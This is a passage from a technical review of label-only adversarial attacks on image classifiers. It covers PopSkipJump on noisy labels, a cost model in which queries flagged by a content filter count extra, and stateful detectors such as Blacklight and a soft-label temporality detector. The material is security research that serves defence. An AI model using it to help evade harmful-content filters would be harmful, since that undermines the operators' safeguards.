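Here $x$ is the position on the line, $z$ the position of the boundary, $s$ the steepness of the change, $\epsilon$ the overall noise level and $\sigma$ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The attacker starts with no preference among the possible values of $z$, $s$ and $\epsilon$, queries the point where the classifier's answer should reveal the most about them, and updates the probability of each value. The search stops when further queries would save fewer queries in the next step than they use.

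That step estimates the normal vector. The attacker uses the fitted noise level to calculate how many test points will give the same expected cosine $C$ that HopSkipJumpAttack achieves without noise:

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1 - C^2} \cdot \frac{D - 1}{\alpha^2}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ measures how strongly a label depends on the direction of the test step. If the classifier gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ is multiplied by $1 - 2\epsilon$. At a sharp boundary, an error rate of 5 per cent requires 23 per cent more test points, and a rate of 10 per cent requires 56 per cent more. Errors affect an average of many labels much less than they affect a binary search.

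Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the attacks on handwritten digits after replacing a fixed share of the labels at random. The median distortions in the table seem to be on a different scale from the earlier figures for digits, so only their ratios matter.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
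| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

PopSkipJump's distortion stayed the same at every noise level. With noisy labels, it used about 36 per cent more queries than plain HopSkipJumpAttack but fewer than half as many as majority voting.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several published defences that add randomness to an ordinary network. They report that PopSkipJump did as well against these defences as HopSkipJumpAttack did against the undefended networks, and conclude that the defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. Random labels can still increase the number of queries an attack needs, and they can make a defence look strong if researchers test it only with attacks designed for fixed labels.

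### When some queries cost more than others

Query counts treat every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for harmful content. An attacker who uploads a harmless picture pays almost nothing, but a picture that the system flags may lead the operator to slow down or close the account. They propose a total cost of

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

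where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the flagged ones, $c_0$ is the basic price of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one.

In their ImageNet test, they treated each image's original class as the flagged one. The table gives the number of queries each attack needed to reach a median $\ell_2$ distortion of 10 or a median $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 8/255.

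| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. This is expected for attacks that test random directions around a boundary point, because a flat boundary puts half of the test points on each side.

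Within each norm, the attacks that used fewer queries also had fewer flagged queries, so giving flagged queries extra weight changes the gaps between the attacks but not their order. The Boundary Attack used less than half as many queries as OPT, but 77 per cent as many flagged ones. HopSkipJumpAttack used 11 times as many queries as RayS, but 7 times as many flagged ones.

The ranking did change when Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to make fewer flagged queries, even though this meant making more unflagged ones. OPT had needed the most queries of the four $\ell_2$ attacks by either count, but its redesigned version made fewer flagged queries than the original Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack.

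How much this helps an attacker depends on how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. On the commercial filter, the redesigned version needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. For HopSkipJumpAttack in the $\ell_2$ norm, flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that the redesigned $\ell_2$ attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. They recommend that future papers report both counts so that readers can weigh them for themselves.

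### Detecting a series of similar queries

An operator can also look for the attack, since most attacks send long series of nearly identical pictures. A stateful detector compares each new picture with a record of earlier ones. Blacklight, a well-known example, rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of small stretches of the picture, and raises an alarm if too many match those of an earlier picture. It can raise false alarms, for example when a security camera sends similar pictures all day.

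In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second check to reduce these false alarms. Their detector uses fingerprints to group similar pictures into a series. Once a series contains at least 15 pictures, the detector looks up the score the classifier gave each one for the first picture's class. In an attack, these scores tend to drift over time because each query depends on earlier answers, but Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in harmless series. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a statistical test for correlation over time, to separate the two cases. The operator can run this check even if the service shows users only the top label.

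Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 stills from video cameras. They used 20 series for each attack. The table shows their results for the two standard label-only attacks, with Blacklight at its default settings and at settings tuned for accuracy. Each cell gives the share of attack queries detected, followed by the false positive rate.

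| Dataset and attack | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 100%, 28% | 73%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack | 100%, 21% | 68%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 83%, 49% | 42%, 0% | 98%, 9% |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack | 98%, 37% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 4% |

The abstract gives a false positive rate of at most 6 per cent, but that is the average over five attacks on ImageNet, and the highest value is 9 per cent. The paper also defines this rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. Under the first definition, which is the usual one, a rate of 4 per cent would mean 40,000 false alarms per million harmless queries. Ordinary traffic may cause fewer, because more than a quarter of the harmless pictures in the test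 were camera stills. Other researchers have reported attacks that escape some detectors of this kind.

On average, the new detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 test points for its first estimate of the normal vector, so an operator who blocked the sender after 45 queries would stop it before it finished its first round. The margin is much smaller for the newest attacks, such as DPAttack, which succeeded on more than half of its ResNet-50 pictures within 50 queries. Lee and colleagues did not test their detector against DPAttack.
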